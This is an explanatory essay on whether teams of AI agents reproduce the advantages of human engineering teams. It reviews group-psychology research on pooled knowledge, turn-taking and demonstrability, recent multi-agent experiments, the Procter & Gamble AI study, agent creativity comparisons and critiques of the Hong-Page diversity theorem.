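# Whether teams of AI agents reproduce the advantages of human engineering teams

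## What a team adds and how to measure it

Human engineering teams can do work that no member could do alone. Their members know different things, discuss problems, pool their findings, catch one another's mistakes and divide the work. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how far groups actually get these benefits, and the results are mixed. AI developers now build teams too, often by running several copies of one language model on the same task and letting them exchange messages. Would a company that can run a thousand copies of a capable model have something like a thousand-person engineering organisation?

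Some forecasters come close to saying that teams of AI agents reproduce the advantages of human teams when they count copies of an AI as researchers. But those advantages have different causes, and a team of copies may have some but not others, so it makes sense to consider each one separately.

### Agents and copies

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, such as running a program or searching the web, observes the result, and repeats this until the task is done. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the loop formally. At each step, the model receives the history of its earlier actions and their results and picks the next action, and the new result is added to the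 history. Under this definition, an agent that rereads and corrects its own work is still one agent, because all the reasoning runs in a single loop. An agent's context is the text it can take into account at one time.

An agent team is two or more agents that work on one task and exchange messages, files or results. Often a lead agent splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, distinguishes subagents, which report only to the agent that started them, from teams, whose members share a task list and write to each other directly. In both cases, each agent has its own context. According to a developer's guide on alexop.dev, a new teammate loads the project's standing instructions and tools but not the lead agent's conversation history, and teammates have no shared memory. They can pass on what they have worked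 out only through files or messages.

Copies of one AI model all run on the same weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, so they start a job with the same skills and gaps. They come to differ through what each one reads and does, and through some randomness in how a model picks its words. People on a human team already differ when they start, after decades of schooling and work.

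Unlike people, agents can also be copied and reset. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, point out that a developer can roll an agent back to an earlier state, replay it, or fork it to try alternatives. A forked copy has everything the original had in its context, which is more than any briefing gives a new colleague. Merging two agents' contexts is harder, because a developer can paste them together only until the text outgrows what the model can take in. Agents therefore usually send each other summaries, which leave things out. Kim and colleagues call this drawback of teamwork a "coordination tax". Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compare a team of agents to a network of computers, where every machine has its own memory and none has a view of the whole.

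### Five advantages and what eats into them

Varied knowledge is the most obvious reason to form a team. Maier (1967), in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, observed that even when one member knows far more than the rest, the others can fill gaps, as when a machinist knows something that the engineer doesn't. He thought variety also helps people out of ruts, because even if each member stubbornly sticks to one approach, their approaches differ. For example, one researcher tries to stop a disease by making people immune, another by destroying the animal that carries it, and a third by changing the environment so that the germ dies before it infects anyone.

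None of this helps if one person does all the talking. Maier wrote that in most groups without a leader, a dominant member emerges through amount of participation, persuasiveness or persistence, none of which has much to do with skill at solving problems. When members participate more equally, the person with the right idea is more likely to be heard.

A group can talk for an hour without pooling its members' private knowledge, because it can spend that time on what everybody already knew. A fact that all the members know can influence the decision even if nobody mentions it, but a fact that only one member knows has no effect until she shares it.

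A team can also catch more errors. A second person can spot a mistake that the first missed, as long as the two don't share the same blind spot and the second person is really checking. Often, the second person accepts the work without checking it. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) describes an earlier study in which students working in pairs mostly accepted each other's statements passively.

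Division of labour differs from all of these because it can help even if the members never improve one another's thinking. Several people can paint a house at once, each doing a different wall, and each can take the part that suits them best. The textbook chapter *Group Performance* calls such tasks divisible and contrasts them with unitary tasks like moving a piano, where everybody has to work on the same thing at the same time.

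Ivan Steiner, a social psychologist, gave the standard account of why groups fall short of all this, in an article of 1966 and a book of 1972:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity depends on what the task demands and what the members bring. Process loss is the gap between that potential and the result, caused by bad timing, low effort or poor discussion. In a rope pull, for example, a group's potential is the sum of what each man can pull alone. In experiments that Max Ringelmann published in 1913, larger groups pulled harder, but their total fell short of that sum. *Group Performance* adds a term for process gain, which occurs when groups do better than their members' abilities would predict.

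In discussions, loss can come from settling too early. Maier reports studies that scored every comment on a proposed solution as positive or negative and kept a running total. The first solution to reach a net score of 15 became the group's choice about 85% of the time, regardless of its quality. Better ideas that came up afterwards had little chance of being chosen. When experimenters asked groups with untrained leaders for a second solution after they had agreed on a first, the second tended to be better, so the groups had been capable of more than their first solution showed.

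How much the process matters depends heavily on the kind of work. *Group Performance* cites a 1974 analysis in which the skill of individual players accounted for 99% of team performance in baseball but only 35% in basketball, where players depend on each other from moment to moment. A programming job in which each team member edits separate files is presumably closer to baseball. For agents, a large part of process loss is coordination cost, meaning the time, tokens (the small units of text that models process and developers usually pay for) and errors involved in dividing the work, communicating and merging results.

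### Three comparisons

Whether a team did well depends on what it is compared with. The best-member comparison sets the team against its strongest member working alone. This is a surprisingly hard test for human teams. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) asked 146 students to imagine they had survived a plane crash in northern Canada and to rank 12 items by importance for survival, first alone and then in 48 groups of about three. The score was the distance from a ranking by experts. On average, the groups did about as well as their average member and 5.5 points worse than their best one. The researchers tried four ways of instructing the groups, including telling them to find their best member and improve on that member's ranking, but the average group did not beat its best member under any of them. A 1997 review, summarised in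 Collins's *Group deliberation*, reached the slightly more favourable conclusion that groups tend to judge more accurately than their typical member but less accurately than their most accurate one.

The test is much easier for a team of copies of one model, because all its members are equally good. Such a team can pass just by getting several tries.

The independent-attempts comparison sets the team against the same number of people or agents working without contact, and keeps their best or majority answer. If the team wins, the contact must have added something. The stricter matched-compute comparison gives a single agent the same total computing budget as the team, so the team can't win merely by using more.

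A team can solve more problems than a single agent but cost more per problem. Suppose one agent solves 50 of 100 problems at $1 per problem. A team of three solves 70, but the messages between agents raise the cost to $6 per problem.

The team beats its best member by 70 to 50. Now let three agents work separately, with a program that recognises a correct answer if any of them finds one. If their failures are independent, all three fail on one problem in eight, so between them they solve about 88, and the team loses. Take the program away and go by majority instead. At least two of the three have to be right, which happens half the time, so the separate agents are back at 50 and the team wins. Finally, give one agent the full $6 per problem. If the extra money gets it to 75, the team was a waste, and if it only gets to 60, the team was worth having. (Copies of one model also tend to fail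 on the same problems, so the 88 is too generous to the separate agents.)

The published comparisons differ along these lines too. Kim and colleagues matched compute, prompts and tools across 260 configurations, and their teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis that splits into parts to 70.0% worse on planning where each step depends on the one before. Lattimer and colleagues compared teams with independent agents on 23 very hard mathematics problems, with all agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a more elaborate organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. That is a big difference from organisation alone, though the step from 35% to 57% is five problems.

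### The letters-to-numbers experiments

Groups of people reliably beat the best of an equal number of individuals working alone on at least one kind of problem. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on Letters-to-Numbers problems* (Laughlin, Bonner and Miner, 2002) introduced a puzzle in which the letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order. On each trial, the solvers propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer, also in letters. The solvers then guess what one letter stands for and learn whether they are right. They try to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible.

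Good questions make a big difference in a puzzle where ten letters each stand for a different digit and sums are answered in letters. If A + B = DG, then D must be 1, because two different digits can't add up to more than 17. Adding all ten letters always gives 45, so the answer reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5.

In a follow-up, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) varied group size from one to five. The study had 760 students, according to Jarrett (2006), *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone, and they asked more complex questions. Pairs did no better than the best of two people working alone. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, which is some reason to doubt that a thousand copies of an AI agent would do much better than a few on a single puzzle.

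Wiley and Jensen ran a smaller version with 90 students and reported the figures in detail. They sorted the students who worked alone into imaginary groups of three and picked the best performer in each.

| | Average trials to solution |
|:--|:--|
| Real groups of three | 6.7 |
| Best of three people working alone | 8.5 |
| Second-best of three | 9.9 |
| Third-best of three | 10.6 |
| Real pairs | 8.87 |
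| Best of two people working alone | 8.87 |

This is an independent-attempts comparison. It also approximates a best-member comparison, because the best of three strangers gives a fair idea of how a group's own best member would have done alone. It is not a matched-compute comparison, which would have given a lone solver three times as long to think.

Part of the advantage seems to have come from checking. Some 60% of people working alone, 53% of pairs and 20% of groups of three asked at least one question whose answer they already had, perhaps in another form, such as F − B after they had learned A + B. With only ten groups of three, the difference is not quite statistically significant. The groups of three also asked more informative questions than even the best individuals.

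Groups win here but lose at ranking survival gear. The usual explanation is demonstrability, meaning how easily members can recognise a correct answer once someone proposes it. In the letters puzzle, a member who has worked out that D is 1 can prove it to the others in one line of arithmetic, but a student who ranks a survival item correctly has no similar way to prove it.

Other tasks fall in between. *Group Performance* describes a riddle about a man who buys a horse for $50, sells it for $60, buys it back for $70 and sells it again for $80. The right answer is that he makes $20, but in one study only 80% of the groups that considered this answer adopted it. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four had to discover a hidden rule. They did as well as the best of four individuals at avoiding rules that contradicted the evidence, but only as well as the second-best at finding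 the correct one. This fits the explanation, because one counterexample proves a rule wrong, whereas a rule that fits all the evidence so far may still be false.

Demonstrability also depends on what people do. *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) reports on a questionnaire that lets teams rate themselves on demonstrability, and gives an example from the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The physicist Richard Feynman brought a piece of rubber from the booster rockets' seals to a meeting, squeezed it in a clamp and put it in ice water. It stayed squashed, and everyone in the room could see that the seals would fail in the cold.

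Software engineers have something similar in automatic checkers, such as test suites and proof checkers, which test whether a piece of work is correct. A team of agents with a good checker doesn't have to argue about which member is right. But a checker helps agents that work separately just as much. In the made-up example, the separate agents solved 38 more problems with a checker, and the team went from beating them to losing to them.

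## Turn-taking in the group intelligence experiments

Maier thought that groups do better when no single member does all the talking. The best-known evidence for this comes from Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010). In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, they asked more broadly whether a group that is good at one kind of task tends to be good at others, as intelligent people are. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five and concluded that some groups are smarter across different kinds of tasks. Members of the smarter groups shared the talking more equally, but their IQs were only slightly higher.

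A developer can give AI agents equal turns with a few lines of code. If groups are smart because their members take equal turns, agent teams can easily have this advantage.

### A general factor for groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use factor analysis to find the single score per person that best accounts for the differences across all the tests. This score, called general intelligence, usually accounts for 30 to 50% of the variance. Woolley and colleagues did the same calculation with groups instead of individuals.

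In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One factor explained 43% of the variance, and the next only 18%. Each group's score on the main factor, which the researchers called c, predicted how well the group played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. The members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.18 with checkers performance, which was not statistically significant.

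A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, found a factor of nearly the same size (44%). The final test this time was an architectural design problem. IQ predicted how well 63 people did on the problem alone, but the average IQ of a group's members again did not significantly predict how well the group did.

The researchers then looked for things that went along with a high c:

| Measure | Correlation with c |
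|:--|:--|
| Spread in members' number of speaking turns | −0.41 |
| Members' average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| IQ of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Members' average IQ | 0.15 |

Social sensitivity here means the score on a test of reading people's mental states from pictures of their eyes. Women did better than men on this test, which largely explained the result for women. The minus sign for speaking turns means that groups in which a few people dominated scored lower. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which is about 17% for unequal turns and c, and about 2% for average IQ and c.

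The turn-taking correlation is uncertain, partly because only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded who spoke. The reported significance level implies about 40 such groups, and with that many, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.6. When the researchers put turn-taking, social sensitivity and the proportion of women into one analysis, only social sensitivity remained statistically significant, by a narrow margin.

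### What other researchers found

Bates and Gupta ran three studies in Britain and India, with 312 people in 106 groups. They found that individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and they argue that smart groups are smart mostly because their members are. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) review the dispute and note that neither equal turn-taking nor social sensitivity was significantly related to group scores in these studies.

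In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found a wider pattern across 19 samples of groups that had taken such test batteries. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor in every attempt, while independent researchers failed partly or completely in all of theirs. This is a reason to be cautious about results from one network of collaborators, though it doesn't show which side is right, because the independent studies were often small and used different tasks.

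The original team has defended and extended its work. In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied to two other critics, Credé and Howardson, who had argued that the factor was too weakly related to many of the tasks and that differences in members' effort and ability might have inflated the correlations. The team answered that the data didn't support these criticisms, but agreed that the measures needed improving. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor. How the members worked together predicted it best, followed by their individual skill and then the make-up of the group.

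However, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies came from the same research programme. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) report a newer analysis of 22 studies, with the same number of people and groups as the earlier analysis. They favour a hierarchy with three factors, which they call collective memory, attention and reasoning. So even people who believe in group intelligence have not settled on its structure. Working well together also involves much more than taking equal turns.

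*High-performing teams* reports the most direct independent test of turn-taking. The researchers put 85 students in 29 groups, gave each student a microphone and had transcribers record everything they said. Groups with more unequal turns scored slightly higher, but the correlation (0.19) was not statistically significant. With 29 groups, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit of equal turns, but a true correlation as strong as −0.41 would be hard to reconcile with their data. Both teams of researchers also used a rather crude measure of inequality, the spread in the number of turns each member took. If a group takes twice as many turns, that spread doubles even when each member's share stays the same.

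The choice of tasks probably explains some of the disagreement about IQ. In the same study, members' average IQ correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on visual pattern puzzles, a standard kind of IQ question, but at only 0.24 with its total score. Woolley and colleagues included typing and shopping tasks, which depend more on coordination. An engineering team needs both IQ and coordination, since some of its problems resemble the puzzles and others resemble typing a document together.

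### Why equal turns might help

Maier argued that equal turns help the person with the right idea to be heard. Equal turns may also limit the influence of confident members. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that confident members often dominate discussions, and other research showing that confidence mainly predicts whether a person would give the same answer again, even a wrong one.

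But equal turns might be a sign that a group works well rather than a cause of it. If all the members understand a problem, they all have something to say, whereas if only one does, she will naturally talk most, and making the others talk more won't help. Members who get along may also both share the conversation and try harder. In the study with microphones, groups with more unequal turns felt much less cohesive (a correlation of −0.57), although they didn't score worse. None of these researchers assigned turns at random, so their correlations can't show which explanation is right.

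The reasons why equal turn-taking may help human teams apply only partly to agents. In a meeting, people have to talk one at a time, so a member who talks for 40 minutes takes that time from everyone else. Agents can all write at once and read everything the others wrote, as long as it fits in their context. Even when agents share the conversation equally, copies of one model that have read the same material may have little to add to one another, and an agent can use its turn just to agree with the others.

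The nearest human equivalent is a group that communicates by text, and the evidence on such groups is also divided. *Not As Smart As We Think* (Barlow and Dennis, 2016) found no general factor in groups working together through computers. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) did find one in groups using text chat, and social sensitivity predicted that factor as well as it did in face-to-face groups.

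### Agents with equal turns and agents with a boss

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, compared flat teams of agents, which had no leader, with hierarchical teams, which had one. In the flat teams, three, five or seven agents answered a question separately, then read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds, and finally voted. Each agent had the same number of turns. In the hierarchical teams, the leader instructed the other agents, read their responses and made the decision, and could overrule the majority.

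The flat teams were 5.26 percentage points more accurate on average across four sets of questions. The advantage was clear on common-sense and multi-step reasoning questions, but not statistically significant on questions about social situations or on recognising hate speech.

The experiment doesn't isolate turn-taking. The flat teams also decided by majority vote, which can improve accuracy even without discussion. A fairer test would have given the hierarchical teams a vote, or compared the flat teams with the same number of agents voting without discussion. The models were also small (seven to eight billion weights), and the questions didn't split into parts that a leader could usefully delegate. The researchers acknowledge that hierarchy may work better on complex tasks with clear subtasks.

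The researchers also tried to make the agents more diverse by assigning each one an age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. This lowered the accuracy of flat teams by 1.35 points and of hierarchical teams by 0.3, perhaps because giving a model a persona doesn't give it new knowledge. When another model, GPT-4o, rated the teams' conversations from 1 to 5, flat teams scored only 2.50 for coordination and for integrating ideas, and hierarchical teams scored 2.42. These ratings are a rough guide, since their correlation with human ratings was 0.42.

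### Teams that learn how to talk

Letting agents manage the conversation themselves doesn't work well either. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let agents talk freely. The teams consistently did worse than their best member, even when told which member that was, and fell short by as much as 41.1% on machine-learning benchmarks.

Later that year, an overlapping group of researchers tried to teach agents how to hold a discussion. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) built a team from OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They chose older models because stronger ones already solve most of the test problems. The team learned from 15 problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest.

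The team learned strategies, which are plans for a conversation. A strategy divides the discussion into phases and sets who takes part in each one, in what order and in what role, and who sees the result. After the team tried a problem, o3-mini read the transcript, diagnosed what went wrong and proposed changes. If a changed strategy solved the problem, the team tried it on five other problems. The researchers kept ten strategies that complemented each other and froze them, so the team learned nothing more during the tests. On each new problem, the team ran all ten strategies, and o3-mini picked the solution with the best-supported reasoning.

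The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and physics problems.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|:--|:--|
| Strongest member, one attempt | 48.8% |
| Debate in three rounds, then a vote | 52.7% |
| Strongest member, most common of ten answers | 55.4% |
| Three copies of o3-mini using the learned strategies | 56.0% |
| o3-mini alone, playing every role in the strategies | 58.7% |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
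| Mixed team using the learned strategies | 66.7% |

The 58.7% score is the matched-compute comparison, because o3-mini had about the same total budget as the team. The 59.0% score counts a problem as solved if any member solved it alone. The team beat that score, so it must have solved some problems that no member had solved separately. On one contest problem, all three members started with wrong answers. o3-mini had the right method but had miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked the correction.

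The three copies of o3-mini did no better than a single o3-mini that played all the parts. This suggests that taking turns adds little when every agent is the same model. However, the test put the copies at a little disadvantage because the researchers had developed the strategies for the mixed team. Under some of these strategies, the other agents give less weight to the third agent if it keeps disagreeing, which makes sense when that agent is DeepSeek but not when it is another copy of o3-mini.

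The mixed team's advantage also depended on the subject. On the hardest of the five sets, the team only tied with o3-mini playing every role, at 39.4%. A second team, with three other models and its own strategies, scored 72.8% on questions about science, general knowledge and logic, against 72.1% for its strongest member given the same compute. At least one of the team's ten solutions was right on 87.9% of these questions, so the team often had the correct answer but picked a different one.

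Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to demonstrability, which they measured by showing ten outside models pairs of the team's solutions, one right and one wrong, and counting how often the models picked the right one. They then ranked all eight sets of problems by this measure and by how far the team beat its strongest member. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the same order), and leaving out any one set changed the correlation little.

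The human experiments would suggest this result, but it is a correlation across eight points. It also doesn't show that demonstrability helps the conversation itself. In the team's final step, a model chose among ten written solutions, so correct answers that are easy to recognise would raise the team's score even if the discussion had contributed nothing.

### Turns and what agents do with them

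The learned strategies provide some evidence on whether turn-taking matters in itself. The ten mathematics strategies contain 23 phases, and in 22 of them all three agents speak exactly once. In the remaining phase, the other two agents check DeepSeek's disputed steps without it. The learned strategies therefore divide turns almost as equally as an ordinary debate does, but they scored 14 points higher.

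The strategies differ from a debate mainly in what the agents have to do with their turns. For example, each agent may have to find one step in another's reasoning and say whether it is right, or try a method that nobody else has used. In two of the science strategies, a designated challenger speaks first and has to estimate the size of an effect that the others had dismissed. (The team also had ten runs and a judge, so these instructions can't take credit for all 14 points.)

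Equal turns don't prevent domination by a majority. On one chemistry question, GPT-4.1 began a debate with the right answer, but after each agent had taken the same number of turns, all three agreed on a wrong one. On a contest problem where two of the three agents were wrong, making the agents check individual steps preserved the correct minority answer.

Equal turns are therefore at most a small part of what makes a team of agents work. In people, they may be a sign that members listen to one another and are willing to object. Agents can take equal turns without doing either, so a developer has to get them to check and challenge each other in some other way. Equal turns may still have some effect of their own, in people or in agents. Researchers could test this by keeping the models, roles and budget the same and changing only how often each member speaks.

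## Variety of knowledge and the product-team experiment

A company that makes aircraft engines needs people who understand combustion, metal fatigue, control software and manufacturing, and nobody has time to master all four. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge grows, each researcher has to specialise in a smaller part of it, so researchers need a team to cover a whole problem.

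Language models have less of this burden. Developers train a model on text from all these fields, and every copy has what the model learned. So one of the main reasons for putting engineers in teams may not apply to agents. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble.

### One person with AI and two people without

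Between May and July 2024, 776 of the company's professionals took part in one-day online workshops. The company normally invents products in small teams drawn from research and development (R&D) and the commercial side, which each do about half the work. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, with or without an AI tool that ran on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from R&D and one from the commercial side. Each person or pair worked on a real need of their own business unit, such as oral care, and submitted one proposal.

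Experts with backgrounds in business and technology scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how. Most proposals got several independent scores. The table shows how much higher each arrangement scored than people working alone without AI, in standard deviations (a measure of how much that group's scores varied).

| Arrangement | Gain in quality |
|:--|:--|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 |
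| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical proposal from two people without AI would beat about 59% of those from people working alone without AI, and a typical proposal from one person with AI would beat about 64%. One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it. People working alone with AI also took about 16% less time than those working alone without it.

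The AI also seems to have supplied knowledge that a colleague from the other department would have brought. The experts rated how technical each proposal was. Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. Employees who rarely worked on new products did about as well alone with AI as pairs in which at least one member developed products regularly.

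Human pairs did not combine their knowledge especially well. Their proposals clustered at the technical and commercial ends of the scale, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues think this reflects the view of the more influential member. Pairs with AI produced more proposals in between. The clustering fits Maier's worry about dominant members, and it means the experiment compared AI with a fairly weak form of teamwork.

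The experiment included no all-agent teams. A person always chose what to ask, judged the answers and decided what to submit, although in many proposals the AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences. The experiment still suggests that a second member adds little if her main contribution is general knowledge of another field, since adding a colleague to a person who already had AI raised average quality by only 0.02 standard deviations. A second copy of the same model would presumably add even less knowledge.

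The second person may still have helped produce the very best ideas. About 6% of people working alone without AI wrote a proposal that ranked in the top tenth, compared with 15% of pairs with AI. Individuals with AI did only slightly better than individuals without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The workshops also covered only the first day of product development. Participants didn't have to build the product or find out months later that the factory couldn't make it, and what people learn that way is often missing from models' training text.

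### Copies with the same idea

The experiment also gives a first sign that agents may lack variety. Proposals written with AI resembled one another more than proposals written without it. When the researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o the same problems with no human help, its proposals were the most alike.

A model with broad knowledge may still lack variety in its approach. It may know about vaccines, pest control and water treatment, yet start with vaccines every time someone asks it to stop a disease. Maier's stubborn researchers had different approaches, but copies of one model may all stick to the same one.

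Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several cases of agents making the same or similar choices. When 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group of agents had instructions to each create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have talked to each other and chosen different projects, but they didn't, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

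The last case is the most worrying for engineering. Two agents that pick the same name for a branch only have a small clash to sort out, but if half of a research group bets on the same two projects, it loses much of the benefit of being a group. These are anecdotes, and Anthropic had no people do the same tasks for comparison. A group of programmers might well produce a few ray tracers too. But the explanation is plausible. Agents differ only in their model, the software around it and their context, so if all three are the same, they will tend to do the same thing. (They may also make the same mistakes, which is a problem when one agent has to check another.)

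Copies should therefore diverge as their contexts do. Anthropic also saw this when it gave 45 agents identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum for coordination. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaws. However, they found about as many flaws per token as agents that worked separately did in the parts of the code that both groups searched, so it isn't clear that the specialisation helped.

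### Agent teams against human teams on creativity

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, found that agent teams were more creative than human teams, even though copies are so alike. They compared 341 ideas from human teams with 4,541 from agent teams, all with three or six members. Each team had to agree on one creative idea for a problem. Some problems were serious, such as plastic waste and staff turnover, and some were deliberately odd, such as a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry".

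Five trained judges rated every idea for novelty and usefulness on a ten-point scale, without knowing whether it came from people or agents. GPT-4.1 had first rewritten all the ideas in the same plain style, at about 100 words each, so that the judges couldn't recognise an AI by its prose. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied novelty by usefulness to get a creativity score. Multiplying lowers the score of ideas that are much stronger on one measure than the other. An idea with 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for usefulness gets 0.09, while an idea with 0.5 for both gets 0.25.

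| | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|:--|:--|:--|:--|
| Human teams | 0.309 | 0.569 | 0.151 |
| Agent teams | 0.532 | 0.583 | 0.297 |

The agents' ideas scored 1.50 standard deviations higher in creativity than the human ones, a very large difference by the standards of psychology. If the scores are normally distributed, the average agent idea would score higher than about 93% of the human ones. All of the advantage came from novelty, since the small difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance.

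Most of this advantage does not come from teamwork. Single agents scored between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model, so one agent already beat the human teams easily. The best team arrangement for each model added only 0.04 to 0.06, and even that overstates the benefit of teamwork, because the researchers compared the single agent with whichever arrangement had scored highest. GPT-4.1 agents that formed a team but didn't discuss their ideas scored 0.212, worse than one GPT-4.1 agent. The human teams were also not very strong, since most of their members were students or job-seekers and they had at most 12 minutes per problem.

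Hu and colleagues tried to add variety by giving some GPT-4.1 agents descriptions of real people to imitate. Teams with a different persona for each member scored 0.267, and teams without personas scored 0.269. The personas made the ideas more useful but less novel, the opposite of what one would want from variety. Increasing team size from three to six didn't help agents or people.

The agents' high novelty scores are some evidence against extreme sameness among their ideas. Although the judges scored ideas one at a time, which could in principle have let many agents score well with the same idea, they rated novelty relative to the other ideas. Over 90% of those came from agents, so the judges should have noticed repetition and marked it down. But the ideas came from several models in 71 different set-ups, so they were probably more varied than the ideas of identical agents would have been.

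### A theorem about diversity and ability

The best-known argument that variety can matter more than ability is a mathematical one. In the model that Hong and Page (2004) set out in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, a group looks for the best of many possible solutions, such as designs for a petrol engine. Each solver is a fixed rule that starts from one solution and moves to another. Hong and Page assume that:

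- a solver never makes a solution worse, and using the same solver twice in a row achieves no more than using it once;
- no solver finds the best solution from every starting point;
- whenever a solution isn't the best, at least one solver can improve it;
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

The solvers take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can find an improvement. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four solutions and three solvers:

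| Start | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|:--|:--|:--|:--|:--|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the ablest. Over the four starting points, its results have an average value of 0.75, against about 0.69 for each of the others. But if it starts at a, it gets stuck at b, and so would a hundred copies of it. Solver 2 can get from b to c, and solver 1 can then get from c to d, so together they always find the best solution. Even solvers 2 and 3 without solver 1 average 0.81, which is more than any number of copies of the ablest solver can manage. (Romaniega writes that a group without solver 1 can't outperform it here, but on average this one does.)

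The theorem compares two groups of the same size. One is drawn at random from the pool of solvers, and the same solver can be drawn more than once. The other consists of the best individual solvers from a separate, much larger random draw. Hong and Page proved that, for suitable group sizes, the random group does better with probability one.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that the theorem is false as stated. Hong and Page had allowed two solutions to have the same value, so solvers could go back and forth between them forever. Ruling out ties fixes this, but Thompson argues that the corrected theorem is trivial. The assumptions guarantee that some solver can improve on any solution except the best, so all the solvers together must find the best one. Copies of the best solver do no better than one copy, and no single solver always succeeds,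 so a group of copies must sometimes fail.

Thompson illustrates this with a die that has one solver on each face. Fifty throws will almost certainly bring up all six solvers. In 10,000 throws, the best solver will come up far more than fifty times, so the fifty best solvers drawn are all copies of it. The theorem therefore compares a group that contains every solver with a group of identical ones, a choice no employer faces. Hong and Page acknowledge that the best solvers are identical only because their version is simplified, and say that in a more general version they would only be similar.

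Someone running AI agents can run many copies of the same agent, so the theorem is in one way more relevant to agents than to people. But its assumption that copies add nothing is harder to accept. Thompson remarks that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would all paint the same wall. Romaniega asks whether 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would be no better than one, when they could divide the work or continue where another left off. Agents can do both. In the experiment by Lattimer and colleagues, agents running the same model solved more problems as a team than separately. But extra copies won't help with a problem that requires an approach none of them would ever try.

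### When variety helps in simulations

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated and extended in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. The solutions are 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value from 1 to 100. A solver has three step lengths, such as 4, 7 and 12, and jumps ahead by one of them whenever that leads to a higher value. Working together, nine random solvers reached an average of 94.8, while the nine best individual solvers reached 92.5. The best solvers tended to share step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

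Thompson attributed the random groups' success to randomness itself, and found that the most diverse groups, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than typical random groups. In response, Grim and colleagues chose groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible. These groups beat the random ones, so the benefit does seem to come from having more methods to try.

They also found a serious limit. On a completely random circle, the best solvers are just lucky, so doing well on one circle gives them no advantage on the next, whereas real engineers can use their skills on more than one engine. When the researchers gave neighbouring points similar values, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of the best solvers usually won, but narrowly (0.760 to 0.756 in one case). When they then allowed a wider range of step lengths, the random groups won again.

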